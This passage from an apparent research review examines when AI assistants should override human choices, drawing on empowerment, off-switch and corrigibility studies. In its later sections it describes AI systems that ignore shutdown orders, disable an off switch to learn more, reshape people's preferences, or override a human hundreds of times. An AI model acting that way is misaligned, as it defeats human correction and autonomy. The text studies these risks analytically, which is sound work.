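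The early interventions did better because they came while the learner was still forming its estimates of which actions are best. Banerjee and colleagues expect the AI to need to keep intervening occasionally with ε-greedy learners, which explore at the same rate throughout.

Three sets of rewards are only an illustration. The last row is also less worrying for assisted exploration than it looks. The learner went back because the AI had made an unattractive arm look good only temporarily. An override doesn't change the rewards, so what the human finds in the last room will still be there when they return. If they try it and go back to their old habit, the assistant has learned something about their preferences.

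Overrides that form a route have to come in the same episode, as the corridor showed, so bunching matters even more for them.

### Taking over only when every goal agrees

The methods so far all aim at a known reward or a target that the AI has chosen. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) allows for a goal that the AI can't see. In shared autonomy, a human pilot and an AI copilot control a machine together. The copilot, called interventional diffusion assistance (IDA), takes over only if its action is better than the pilot's for every possible goal.

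The copilot sees the pilot's proposed action $h$ and produces an alternative $a$. (It does so with a diffusion model, a neural network that here nudges the pilot's action towards what an expert might do.) Then it holds a vote among the possible goals $\theta$:

$$A = \frac{1}{|\Theta|}\sum_{\theta} \text{sign}\big[Q(s,a;\theta) - Q(s,h;\theta)\big]$$

The copilot takes over if $A = 1$, which means the vote is unanimous. This rule limits takeovers by itself, so there is no budget. The values $Q$ come from an expert program that McMahan and colleagues trained with full access to goals and rewards.

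In a test of IDA, eight people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player has to land a spacecraft between two flags. Only the player knew which of nine possible places the flags were in.

| Who is in control | Landed on target | Crashed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% |
| Human with a copilot that adjusts every action | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% |
| Human with IDA | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% |

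The participants, who didn't know which version they were playing, rated IDA as easier and more controllable than the constant copilot. IDA works well here because tipping over is bad wherever the flags are, so the AI can keep the spacecraft upright while the human chooses the destination.

McMahan and colleagues also tested what happens when the copilot doesn't know the range of possible goals. A simulated pilot, which sometimes acted at random, had to move a robot arm to targets. The pilot hit 1.6 targets a minute alone and 3.3 with IDA and the true range of goals. It hit 2.9 when the copilot made up a list of goals from places the arm could reach next, and 2.4 when the expert had trained on only five fixed targets.

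However, requiring a unanimous vote rules out the most useful overrides for exploration. The rule works well for stopping the newcomer driving into the river, but it won't introduce them to a new restaurant. In the corridor, going on is better than leaving if the last room is worth 1, and worse if it is worth 0 or $-c$, so the vote is never unanimous and the assistant never steps in. A majority vote wouldn't help, because it counts the goals under which an action is better but ignores how much better it is under each.

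### Spending a budget without seeing the reward

To use any of these methods for overrides, an assistant must first replace the reward with something else. In most cases the natural substitute is a belief over goals, as in the algorithm from the earlier section on computing overrides.

| Method | Where its knowledge of the reward comes from | What could replace it | Has anyone tested the replacement? |
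|---|---|---|---|
| *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* | Results of recorded games | The human's predicted reward under each possible goal, averaged over the belief | Apparently not |
| Dieckow and Murena | The AI knows the task's rewards | A belief over goals as well as habits | De Peuter and Kaski tested a similar idea, with simulated humans who knew their goals |
| Chen and colleagues | The AI knows the rewards or sees them | A list of possible goals to plan for after exploring | Not with a human who is still learning |
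| Torrey and Taylor | The teacher has mastered the task | The gain from a whole route, averaged over the belief | Apparently not |
| Banerjee and colleagues | The AI has its own target | A target chosen for what the human would learn from it | Apparently not |
| McMahan and colleagues | An expert trained with rewards for each goal | Made-up goals | Yes, in simulation, though the pilot knew the goal and the expert still trained with rewards |

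A budget is easy to add to that algorithm. The assistant can subtract a penalty from each plan's simulated total for every override the plan uses, similar to the penalty in RFE-β, or it can discard any plan that might exceed a cap on overrides.

In the corridor example from that section, with its uncertain last room and 100 episodes left, one trip raises the expected total for a map-learner by 0.60 and takes five overrides. The trip is therefore worthwhile if the human's loss from each override is less than 0.12.

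The Q-learner requires more overrides, because the assistant needs a second look in room five and then has to keep overriding if the human likes the last room. On average this takes about nine overrides for an expected gain of 0.56, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty per override is below about 0.06. Nobody appears to have measured how large this penalty is for a real person.

With a cap, the type of learner matters even more. If the cap is 14, the assistant should take a map-learner to the last room, but with a Q-learner it shouldn't begin. It has to make this choice before the first trip, when both kinds of human behave identically.

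## Can an AI help by widening the human's options?

An assistant can use a belief over the human's goals in place of the reward when deciding how to use its override budget, but if the belief is wrong, the overrides will be too. In one line of research, the assistant ignores goals and instead increases the human's power to affect what happens next. The usual measure of that power is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005.

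Nobody appears to have tested this idea on a human who is still learning the rewards of an MDP. The experiments below mostly involve real or simulated people who already had a goal, and the corridor results at the end are calculations.

### Dead ends and junctions

Empowerment is the greatest possible mutual information between what someone does over the next $T$ steps and where they end up:

$$\mathcal{E}_T(s) = \max_{p}\; I(A_1, \ldots, A_T;\, S_T \mid s)$$

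Here $p$ is any way of choosing the actions at random, and $I$ is again the number of bits by which knowing one thing (the actions) reduces the uncertainty about another (the final state). Take a single step in two parts of the town:

- At a dead end, the newcomer is in the same place afterwards whatever they do. With only one possible outcome, there is no uncertainty for the actions to remove, so empowerment is 0 bits.
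- At a junction, four turnings lead to four different streets. If the newcomer picks evenly among them, there are $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of uncertainty about the next street, and knowing the turning removes all of it. No other way of picking gives more, so empowerment is 2 bits.

When nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different places the person can reach in $T$ steps. A fifth turning into one of the same four streets would not increase it. If fog made every turning lead to one of the four streets at random, the newcomer would still end up on each street equally often, but empowerment would fall to 0 because the choice of turning would no longer affect which street they reached.

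An assistant that knows the dynamics can calculate all this without seeing a single reward.

### Counting where random moves lead

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for Assistance via Empowerment), add the measure to the assistant's own reward:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathcal{E}(\text{human's state})$$

The first term covers matters such as avoiding collisions, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets how much empowerment counts.

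In Du and colleagues' grid world, a simulated human heads for a goal with heavy blocks in the way. The assistant can move the blocks but doesn't know the goal. It estimates empowerment by simulating 1,000 random sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different arrangements they lead to. The researchers compared this assistant with ones that infer the goal from the human's moves. The table gives the success rate over 100 trials and the average number of steps in the successful ones.

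| Assistant | Human trapped in a corner | Human trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal from every square | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Raises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

Goal inference is the better method if the list of goals is short and correct. It failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The human then waited beside the block, so the assistant got no further evidence and both stayed stuck. The empowerment assistant never got stuck, but it took longer.

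End states can't be usefully counted when positions are continuous, so Du and colleagues instead use the variance of the end positions of random rollouts. This is a crude substitute. Two end points 10 metres apart have a variance of 25, while four end points spaced a metre apart have a variance of only 1.25, although the four offer more choice. Scatter from fog also raises the variance, so it is mistaken for control unless the noise is about the same everywhere.

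They tried it in Lunar Lander, the game McMahan and colleagues later used to test their copilot. A simulated pilot that took the wrong action 30 per cent of the time landed successfully in 11.6 per cent of games when flying alone, 8.5 per cent with an ordinary copilot and 30.7 per cent with a copilot that also received the empowerment bonus. For a pilot that kept repeating its last action, the bonus made almost no difference (37.3 per cent with it, 38.4 per cent without).

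Twenty real people then played 50 games with each copilot. They landed successfully in 33 per cent of games with the bonus and 17 per cent without it, a highly significant difference. They also said the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier. The bonus is supposed to increase the player's control, but players' ratings of how much control they had were not significantly higher with it after correction for the number of questions. Several players noticed that the copilot gave them more stability but less control over moving left and right.

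The study is good evidence that the bonus helps people fly, but weaker evidence that an AI can help without knowing the human's goal, because the copilot's training reward depended on landing at the right site, even though the copilot couldn't see where that was. The bonus had a weight of only 0.001. When the weight was too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a lander can reach more places from the air than from the ground.

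### Learning whether the human's action mattered

Random rollouts become less useful in larger worlds, so *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that learns the measure from the human's behaviour, called Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR). ESR uses "effective empowerment", which is the mutual information between later states and the actions the human actually takes, rather than the maximum that any way of choosing actions could give.

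A neural network learns to recognise which later state followed from a given situation, among decoys taken from other moments. It learns this once with the human's action as an input and once without. Apart from a constant, the difference between the two scores estimates

$$\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a)}{P(s^+ \mid s)}$$

where $a$ is the human's action and $s^+$ is a state some random number of steps later. Suppose that half of all evenings at this corner lead to the river, and every evening with a left turn does. A left turn followed by the river then scores $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. If the assistant drives to the river whatever the newcomer does, the score is 0. The assistant trains by trial and error to make these scores large, both now and later in the game.

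Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment and reward:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}$$

Here $\mathcal{J}$ is the human's reward averaged over all possible goals, and $\beta$ is how reliably the human picks better actions. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees some minimum average reward. The proof assumes that all goals are equally likely, that every state is reachable, that the assistant looks far enough ahead, and that the human chooses according to the true values of the actions. The human in the corridor violates the last assumption. The guarantee also applies only to the average over goals, so it can hold while a particular person does badly.

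With two blocks in Du and colleagues' grid world, ESR and AvE performed about equally well. With more blocks, AvE did worse than an assistant that moved blocks at random, and ESR did much better than either. The next experiments used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A network that imitates human play took the human's role.

| Kitchen | ESR | Inferring the reward | AvE | Random assistant |
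|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one game, the ESR assistant ignored a nearly full pot, waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot, and then added another onion to the same pot. Following the human's lead like this works well if the human has a reason for choosing the empty pot, but it would not help someone who chose it because they had never tried the other one.

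No real person took part in these tests.

### Finishing the predictable part

Language-model assistants face a similar choice between acting and leaving a decision to the human. A coding assistant that writes a long block often gets one decision wrong, which the programmer then has to find and fix. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) describes an assistant trained to write the obvious next code and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

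The assistant trains on programs that people have written, each cut at a random point. A language model estimates how predictable the continuation is, and the assistant learns to produce the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and each piece of text has a probability of 0.95, the assistant writes 13 pieces and stops, since $0.95^{13} \approx 0.51$ and $0.95^{14} \approx 0.49$. If the first piece after the cut has a probability of 0.3, the assistant writes nothing.

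In a study with 18 programmers, 78 per cent preferred this assistant to a strong baseline. The assistant made 38 per cent fewer suggestions than the baseline, and the programmers accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often. In tests that used a language model in place of the programmer, it raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192 per cent over an assistant trained on ordinary code.

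The method relies on predictable actions being unimportant, but when a human under-explores, their predictable actions can be the important ones. The human in the corridor leaves room one with probability 0.95, so an assistant with this rule would treat leaving as routine and do it for them. Like the copying assistant in the bandit, it would remove the rare whims that might have led to a discovery.

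*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, uses a different idea of empowerment that better fits the example of the human in the corridor. It treats values as something each person has to discover, and argues that an assistant that substitutes its own judgement for people's risks disempowering them even if their abilities are unaffected. By that standard, taking someone to the last room once and then letting them decide looks much better than deciding for them every evening.

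### Whose options?

An assistant can widen one person's options by narrowing somebody else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant in 400 random layouts of a five-by-five grid with boxes. They trained assistants either to raise the user's effective empowerment or to infer and serve the user's goal, then checked whether the bystander's effective empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

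| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses: raising empowerment | Bystander loses: inferring the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Their definition counts any drop, however small, so the lower figures are less alarming than they look, but the 96 per cent is hard to dismiss. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment on the assumption that the bystander moves at random, so it had less reason to interfere. Some of the harm came from neglect. In one layout, the assistant never freed a bystander trapped in a corner by boxes, because the user never needed to go there.

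Adding the two people's empowerment together mostly solved the problem. The bystander gained in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts where they had been losing out, and saw no significant change in the rest. However, the user's reward fell significantly, and the equal weights were arbitrary.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a weighting from stated principles. They also replace the measure itself, because mutual information takes no account of whether a person can reach the goals they might have. Let $C(g)$ be the probability that the person would attain goal $g$ if they wanted it, behaving as they really do, with a discount for delay. Their measure of individual power, with the parameter value they recommend, is

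$$\log_2 \sum_g C(g)^2$$

The junction with four exits has five goals, which are the four streets and the junction itself, already attained. Ignoring the discount, a newcomer who knows the map has $\log_2 5 = 2.3$ bits of power. A newcomer who doesn't know which exit leads where reaches any given street with probability 1/4 and has $\log_2(1 + 4/16) = 0.3$ bits. Ordinary empowerment is 2 bits for both, although only the newcomer who knows the map can choose which street to reach.

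Heitzig and Potham combine the scores of several people by giving the most weight to whoever has the fewest bits. If their inequality parameter is 1, two people with 3 bits each have a combined score of 2.0, while one person with 5 bits and another with 1 bit have a combined score of 0.9. The work is purely theoretical, as is the similar proposal in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025).

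### Do people look for options when they explore?

If people naturally seek out new places or more control, they may need fewer overrides than the ε-greedy human in the corridor. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, let 24 adults and 26 children play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes. Nobody told them what to aim for and they saw no score. The researchers then calculated three quantities from the recordings:

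- entropy, or how varied the states were that the player visited
- information gain, which rewards transitions the player has rarely seen
- empowerment, added up over all the states and based on the transitions the player had experienced

Players with more entropy and more empowerment made more of the game's possible discoveries, such as new tools. Information gain showed no such link, perhaps because players can gain a lot of information by trying actions that do nothing. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that entropy may be the better guide early on and empowerment later.

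This doesn't show that people were seeking either. The empowerment measure barely counts actions the player hasn't tried, so players who discover more will tend to score higher, whatever their motive. Stronger evidence may come from Brändle and colleagues' study of Little Alchemy, a game in which players combine elements to make new ones. As Lidayan and colleagues summarise it, players appeared to prefer actions that opened up more possible actions later. Lidayan and colleagues also cite studies in which people sought novelty, information or a feeling of progress, so there is probably no single drive.

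The most important finding for an assistant is that these people explored without any reward. The human in the corridor example tries the next room only by accident, but a curious person might walk to the end in the first week. An assistant that assumes the ε-greedy model would then use overrides on someone who didn't need them. However, a game invites exploration, and we can't infer from twenty minutes of play how curious people are when they choose dinner after a long day.

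### Holding the last door open

We can try the objective in the corridor by counting the last room and the street outside as two different places. From any of the five rooms, the human can end up either outside or further along, no matter how many steps ahead we look, so each of these rooms is worth 1 bit. The last room and the street are worth 0 bits because the episode ends there.

An assistant that adds up the empowerment of the states the human visits, as in AvE, gets 1 bit if the human leaves at once and 5 bits if they walk to room five. It therefore overrides the human in the first four rooms. In room five, both actions lead to 0 bits, so it lets the human leave, and it does the same the next evening.

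For a map-learner without whims, with 100 episodes left and the same uncertain last room as before (worth −10 at worst), the results are:

| Plan | Overrides | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never override | 0 | 10.00 |
| Take the human to the last room once, then hold back | 5 | 10.60 |
| Maximise empowerment | 400 | 6.00 |

The empowerment assistant overrides the human 400 times and never shows them the last room. A human with whims would go through the last door about once in 20 evenings, so this assistant might cause the discovery by accident. If the room were terrible, they would wander in just as often, and the assistant would bring them back to the door the next day.

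Under effective empowerment, the AI should not override the human. During an override, the human's proposal has no influence on the next state, so that step is worth 0 bits. The human goes on with probability 0.05, which makes their free choice in any room worth 0.29 bits, counting only its effect on the next state. Forcing four steps and then letting the human choose gives a total of 0.29 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for never overriding.

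Neither version sends the human through the last door, because the value of that trip lies in what the human learns from it. A visit doesn't change the dynamics, so it doesn't change empowerment. Heitzig and Potham's measure does reflect one kind of learning, since showing the newcomer a map raises it by 2 bits. But it gives every possible goal equal weight, so finding out which street has the good restaurant doesn't raise it. Reward-free exploration at least aims to get the human to every place that might matter.

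Empowerment is more useful for deciding which overrides to make in an emergency. An AI guided by it would step in when the human is about to lose control or enter a place with no way out, and the alternative keeps more outcomes within their reach. It would hold back when the human is choosing between outcomes that leave them equally free. Empowerment is a bad guide when someone wants to commit to something. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child, a choice no assistant should try to prevent even though it leaves them with far fewer choices of holiday.

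One could keep the belief over goals and add empowerment as a small bonus, but would have to choose its weight carefully. In the corridor, a bonus of 0.012 units of reward per bit is enough to make an assistant that uses the AvE sum prefer 100 evenings at the last door to a single trip through it.

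## Is it safe for an AI to override people whose goals it does not know?

The assistant with the empowerment bonus would keep someone at the last door for 100 evenings, and it would be pursuing its objective well by doing so. The human therefore needs some protection in case the objective is wrong. The usual proposal in alignment research is to leave the assistant uncertain about what the human wants, which gives it a reason to watch the human and defer to them, but that reason is weaker when the human doesn't know what they want either.

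Most of the theorems below concern humans who know their goals. The calculations for a human who is still learning extend those models to the corridor, and nobody appears to have tested them experimentally.

### A human with something to teach

In an assistance game, only the human knows the goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that the human teaches and the robot learns without being told to, because doing so raises the reward they share.

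For example, suppose a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple $1-\theta$. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta = 0.52$, a human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that interpreted this as a preference for paperclips would make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, they give up 0.04 but show that they have no strong preference. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

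People seem to choose actions that teach a robot their goals. In the user study in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, participants were more successful at a shared task with a robot that interpreted their actions as teaching than with one that interpreted them literally. One participant described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes quickly.

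The human in the corridor can't do anything similar, because they have no opinion of the last room to convey.

### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the argument for deference as a game with one decision. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know whether it would help the human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

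If the human always judges correctly, waiting for their decision is never worse than the alternatives, because they will allow a good action and stop a harmful one. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting at once is worth $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ on average, and waiting for a perfect judge is worth 0.6. For a human who makes mistakes, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a general formula. If the human judges wrongly with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad, it becomes

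$$0.6\,(1-e) - 0.4\,e = 0.6 - e.$$

(The printed theorem has an error in its last term, so this report uses the correct version from the proof.) The robot should therefore wait only if $e$ is below 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

Now suppose the action is going through the last door. Before their first visit, the human refuses 95 per cent of the time, whatever is behind it. They are wrong with probability $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.59$, and waiting is worth 0.01. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the human's choice has nothing to do with the action's value, the off switch might as well be triggered by lightning. In that case, waiting can't be worth more than the better of acting and switching off.

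But a human who tries something once can judge it afterwards. Suppose the same action is available on ten evenings, and the human learns what it is worth by trying it once.

| What the assistant does | Human who tosses a coin until they have tried it | Human who refuses until they have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Acts every evening | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Waits for permission every evening | 5.0 | 0 |
| Acts once, then waits for permission | 5.6 | 5.6 |

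If the human learns from experience, the off-switch argument therefore supports overriding them once and then deferring to them. Acting every evening is a poor strategy with either human, and even a human who starts by guessing does well if the assistant waits.

On the first evening, though, only the accuracy of the assistant's estimate that the action is good with probability 0.6 protects the human. If the true probability is 0.3, the human loses 0.4 on average that evening, and nothing they proposed beforehand could have corrected the estimate.

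### If the assistant misjudges the human

The assistant also has to estimate $e$. If the human is right nine times in ten ($e = 0.1$) but the assistant thinks they are guessing ($e = 0.5$), it acts and gets 0.2 when waiting would have been worth 0.5. If the human is guessing but the assistant trusts them, it waits and gets 0.1 instead of 0.2. The first mistake loses three times as much as the second, so an assistant that considers the two kinds of human equally likely, which makes the average $e$ 0.3, should wait. However, the human at the last door is a worse judge than a guesser, and trusting them loses 0.19.

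*Should Robots be Obedient?* studies the same trade-off for a robot that receives a series of orders from a human who knows the goal. If its model of the human is right, a robot that acts on the preferences it infers does at least as well as one that obeys every order. It does better if the human ever makes mistakes. With a wrong model, the result depends on the type of error:

- If the model leaves out something the human cares about, the robot obeys too rarely and can do worse than a blindly obedient one.
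- If the model includes things the human doesn't care about, the robot obeys more than it needs to, but still comes out ahead.
- If the robot misjudges how often the human makes mistakes, the theoretically best method of inference can change its actions. A simpler method, which picks the preferences that make the orders most probable, takes the same actions as before.

The researchers therefore recommend erring towards obedience, and suggest a trial period. In their simulations, the robot obeyed the first ten orders and checked how often its model would have agreed with an opening order. If the model would not have agreed nearly always, the robot kept obeying.

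A trial period conflicts only slightly with the earlier finding that an assistant should override early or not at all. With 100 episodes left and a last room worth −10 at worst, waiting ten episodes lowers the trip's expected gain from 0.60 to 0.52. Meanwhile, the assistant can check its model of how the human learns, and it might find that this human is curious and walks to the end unaided.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the assistant as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants defers more but is less useful, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from.

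They also acknowledge that their argument assumes the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If there is another source, the robot may do better to disable the switch, find out whether the action is good, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of other sources as a third condition for deference, alongside well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human. The override problem does not meet this condition, because the assistant learns most by forcing the trip and watching what the human does afterwards.

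### A message the human never sent

An AI is corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) takes this definition from Soares and colleagues. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows that a robot can fail to be corrigible even when the human knows exactly what they want.

A human and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each has one more to place. The human wants a shape that needs both remaining blocks at the side. The robot thinks the human may want a different shape, with one block at the side and one on top.

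The human puts a block at the side, which fits both shapes. A robot that reads this literally reasons that someone who wanted the other shape would have started at the side half the time. If it gave the right shape a probability of $b$ beforehand, it now gives it

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

For $b = 0.2$ this probability is $1/3$, so the robot still assigns the other shape a higher probability and puts its block on top. The human would also have spoilt the shape by putting their own block on top. Whenever $b$ is below $1/3$, the human cannot stop the robot from building the wrong shape.

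The robot can solve this problem by assuming that the human chose the action knowing how a literal-minded robot would interpret it. Someone who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top, which is unambiguous, so a block at the side must mean that the human wants both there. The researchers prove that this reasoning identifies the goal in one step, and that the pair then does as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The proof requires that every goal has its own signal, that sending the signal loses no reward, and that the human is perfectly rational in the limit. The researchers checked the result by calculation on this two-shape example, without human participants.

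If the human is still learning, the robot mistakes their actions for deliberate signals. It would treat the newcomer's habit of leaving room one as such a signal and become certain that they want to leave. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) found a similar weakness in the bandit with a learning human. A human and robot that use the human's choices purely as a code can do arbitrarily badly if the two use different codes.

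Taking the human's actions at face value has some merit, because a robot that responds strongly to them leaves the human in control. But such a robot would never get someone who explores too little to try anything new.

### Means mistaken for ends

The assistant can also misread the choices of someone who is behaving sensibly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, her assistant should cook more of them, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

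Confusing the two can do much more harm than it seems, as they show in an MDP with three states. In the town version of this MDP, the newcomer spends most evenings at home, which is worth 0. About once in 100 evenings, the newcomer gets a chance to queue for a concert. An evening in the queue is miserable and worth −1, but the concert the next evening is worth 20. Over the long run, going to concerts is worth an average of $19/102$, or about 0.19, per evening.

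Suppose the assistant notices that the newcomer always joins the queue and infers that queueing is worth +1. It then calculates that concerts yield $21/102$, or 0.21, per evening, while staying in the queue forever yields 1. So it keeps the newcomer in the queue, which is actually worth −1 per evening, the worst possible result.

Marklund and colleagues prove that if the concert is good enough and rare enough, even a slight confusion of this kind leads to the worst policy. The confusion arises easily when people compare single steps and take into account what each step leads to, because a standard method for learning rewards from their choices then recovers each state's long-run value instead of its reward. Marklund and colleagues cite an AI that learned the game Montezuma's Revenge from human feedback and climbed a ladder that leads towards a key, but stayed on the top rung.

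Marklund and colleagues consider choices people make to get a later reward. Exploratory choices, made to get information, raise the same problem. If the newcomer tries eel once out of curiosity, an assistant that treats every order as a sign of what they like will serve more eel. The assistant should wait to see whether they order it again, and its model of the human should allow for acting out of curiosity.

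### Finding out or being shaped

Even an assistant that correctly infers a person's preferences from their choices can change those preferences. Suppose the newcomer's first month in town settles whether they come to love noodles, which are sold every evening, or fresh fish, which is sold only on Fridays. An assistant that maximises their total enjoyment will serve noodles all month, because a noodle lover can have their favourite food more often.

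*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the MDP so that the reward parameters $\theta$ can change and the AI can influence the change. The same step can then be good under one $\theta$ and bad under another. The paper concludes that existing alignment techniques may systematically encourage questionable influence. It is also not obvious whether the person's judgement before the change or after it should count.

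*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to tell learning from influence. In its example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the career recommended by the first parent they ask. Being a banker gives a reward of 10 to someone who wants to be a banker, and being a doctor gives a reward of 1 to someone who wants to be a doctor.

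| What the parents would say | What the child's choice of parent does | Armstrong and colleagues' term |
|---|---|---|
| The same career, equally likely to be either | Nothing, since both give the same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to name either career, independently | It can change the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother would say banker, the father doctor | It decides the career | Riggable |

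In the last row, a child who wants a high score asks the mother. They would still ask her if doing so lowered the reward from either career by 2, because they would be comparing 8 as a banker with 1 as a doctor. They would then be worse off, by the standards of both careers, than if they had held the same goal and asked the father.

The test for an override is whether the assistant expects it to change what the human is likely to want. Suppose the assistant predicts a 1 per cent chance that the human will like the last room after one trip. If it predicts the same chance after twenty trips, the trips only reveal a taste the human already has. If the prediction rises to 30 per cent after twenty, the extra trips are creating the taste.

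This test doesn't catch every problem. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that is assigned a side by a coin toss. The same toss determines whether its goal is a win for white or for black. Before the toss, the program can swap the two goals. Each goal still has a probability of one half, but the program now gets its reward by losing, which is much easier.

The test would also rule out some things people value, such as learning to enjoy olives or opera. Armstrong and colleagues propose making any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on a counterfactual. One natural version would use what the human would have come to want without the assistant. That gives no answer about the last room for the human in the corridor, because without the assistant they would almost certainly never see it.

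### Permission for the whole trip

So far, the human's wishes have mattered only as evidence about what is good for them. But many people would object to an override even if it worked, because they want to make their own decisions. The off-switch calculation could include this preference. If deciding for themselves is worth $v$ to the human, waiting is worth $0.6 - e + v$, and the assistant should wait whenever $e$ is below $0.4 + v$. With $v = 0.2$, it would wait even for the human at the last door.

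That still lets a large enough benefit outweigh the objection. A person might instead think that nobody may steer them without permission, however large the benefit. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) similarly distinguishes a preference that the assistant infers from a mandate to act.

The case for overriding without permission is strongest for a human who would love the last room. They lose 0.85 every evening and would probably agree afterwards that five forced steps were worth it. But the assistant can't identify this human in advance, and in the running example the other 99 in 100 find nothing they want. Approval afterwards is also poor evidence if the assistant has influenced what the human now likes.

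Advice avoids these objections, and people learn more from steps they choose. But by the earlier calculation, a human advised one step at a time would hardly ever reach the end of the corridor.

The assistant could instead ask once each evening, in room one, for permission to take the human all the way. In the experiment by Pandya and colleagues, people followed suggestions 4 per cent of the time. A human who agrees at that rate says yes after 25 evenings on average. For the map-learner with 100 episodes left and a last room worth −10 at worst, asking until the trip is no longer worthwhile gives an expected gain of 0.41, about two thirds of the 0.60 from forcing the trip at once.

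Nobody appears to have measured how often people would agree to a whole trip, and asking every night would annoy some of them. Neither the human nor the AI knows what is in the last room, so the human can agree to go and look but can't give informed consent to what is there.

### Veto, visibility and a way back

Someone who agreed in room one may regret it in room three, so they also need a way to stop. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows why it isn't enough for the assistant to treat a request to stop as more evidence to weigh.

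In his example, an AI chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which. One AI in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it values the worst outcome at +54. It takes the risky option whatever the human says, and ignores an order to shut down before the harm occurs. In 5 per cent of cases, the AI has this error and the risky option is worth −50. This lowers the expected value by 2.5, making it negative however the human behaves. Uncertainty about the human's goal doesn't help, because the error is in something the AI treats as certain.

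If the AI is built to obey the shutdown order regardless of its beliefs, the human can ask for the safe option and shut down any AI that doesn't comply. The expected value is then $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$. The protection fails again if the AI can bypass the point where the human can stop it. Rewarding the AI for accepting shutdown doesn't solve this, because a large enough reward makes even a working AI shut itself down.

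Carey's argument supports a veto that works independently of the assistant's model, so that when the human says stop, their own action goes through. It also means that the assistant must not control when the veto is available, for instance by saving its overrides for moments when the human is distracted. A useful definition for checking this comes from *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which counts an off switch as functional only if waiting and then receiving the order to switch off leads to the off state.

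A veto doesn't improve the assistant's judgement, and an under-explorer may use it out of habit. If the human cancels each forced step with probability 0.5, they reach the last room on only 3 per cent of trips. The veto therefore works best together with permission for the whole trip, so that the human uses it when something seems wrong rather than because the next room is unfamiliar.

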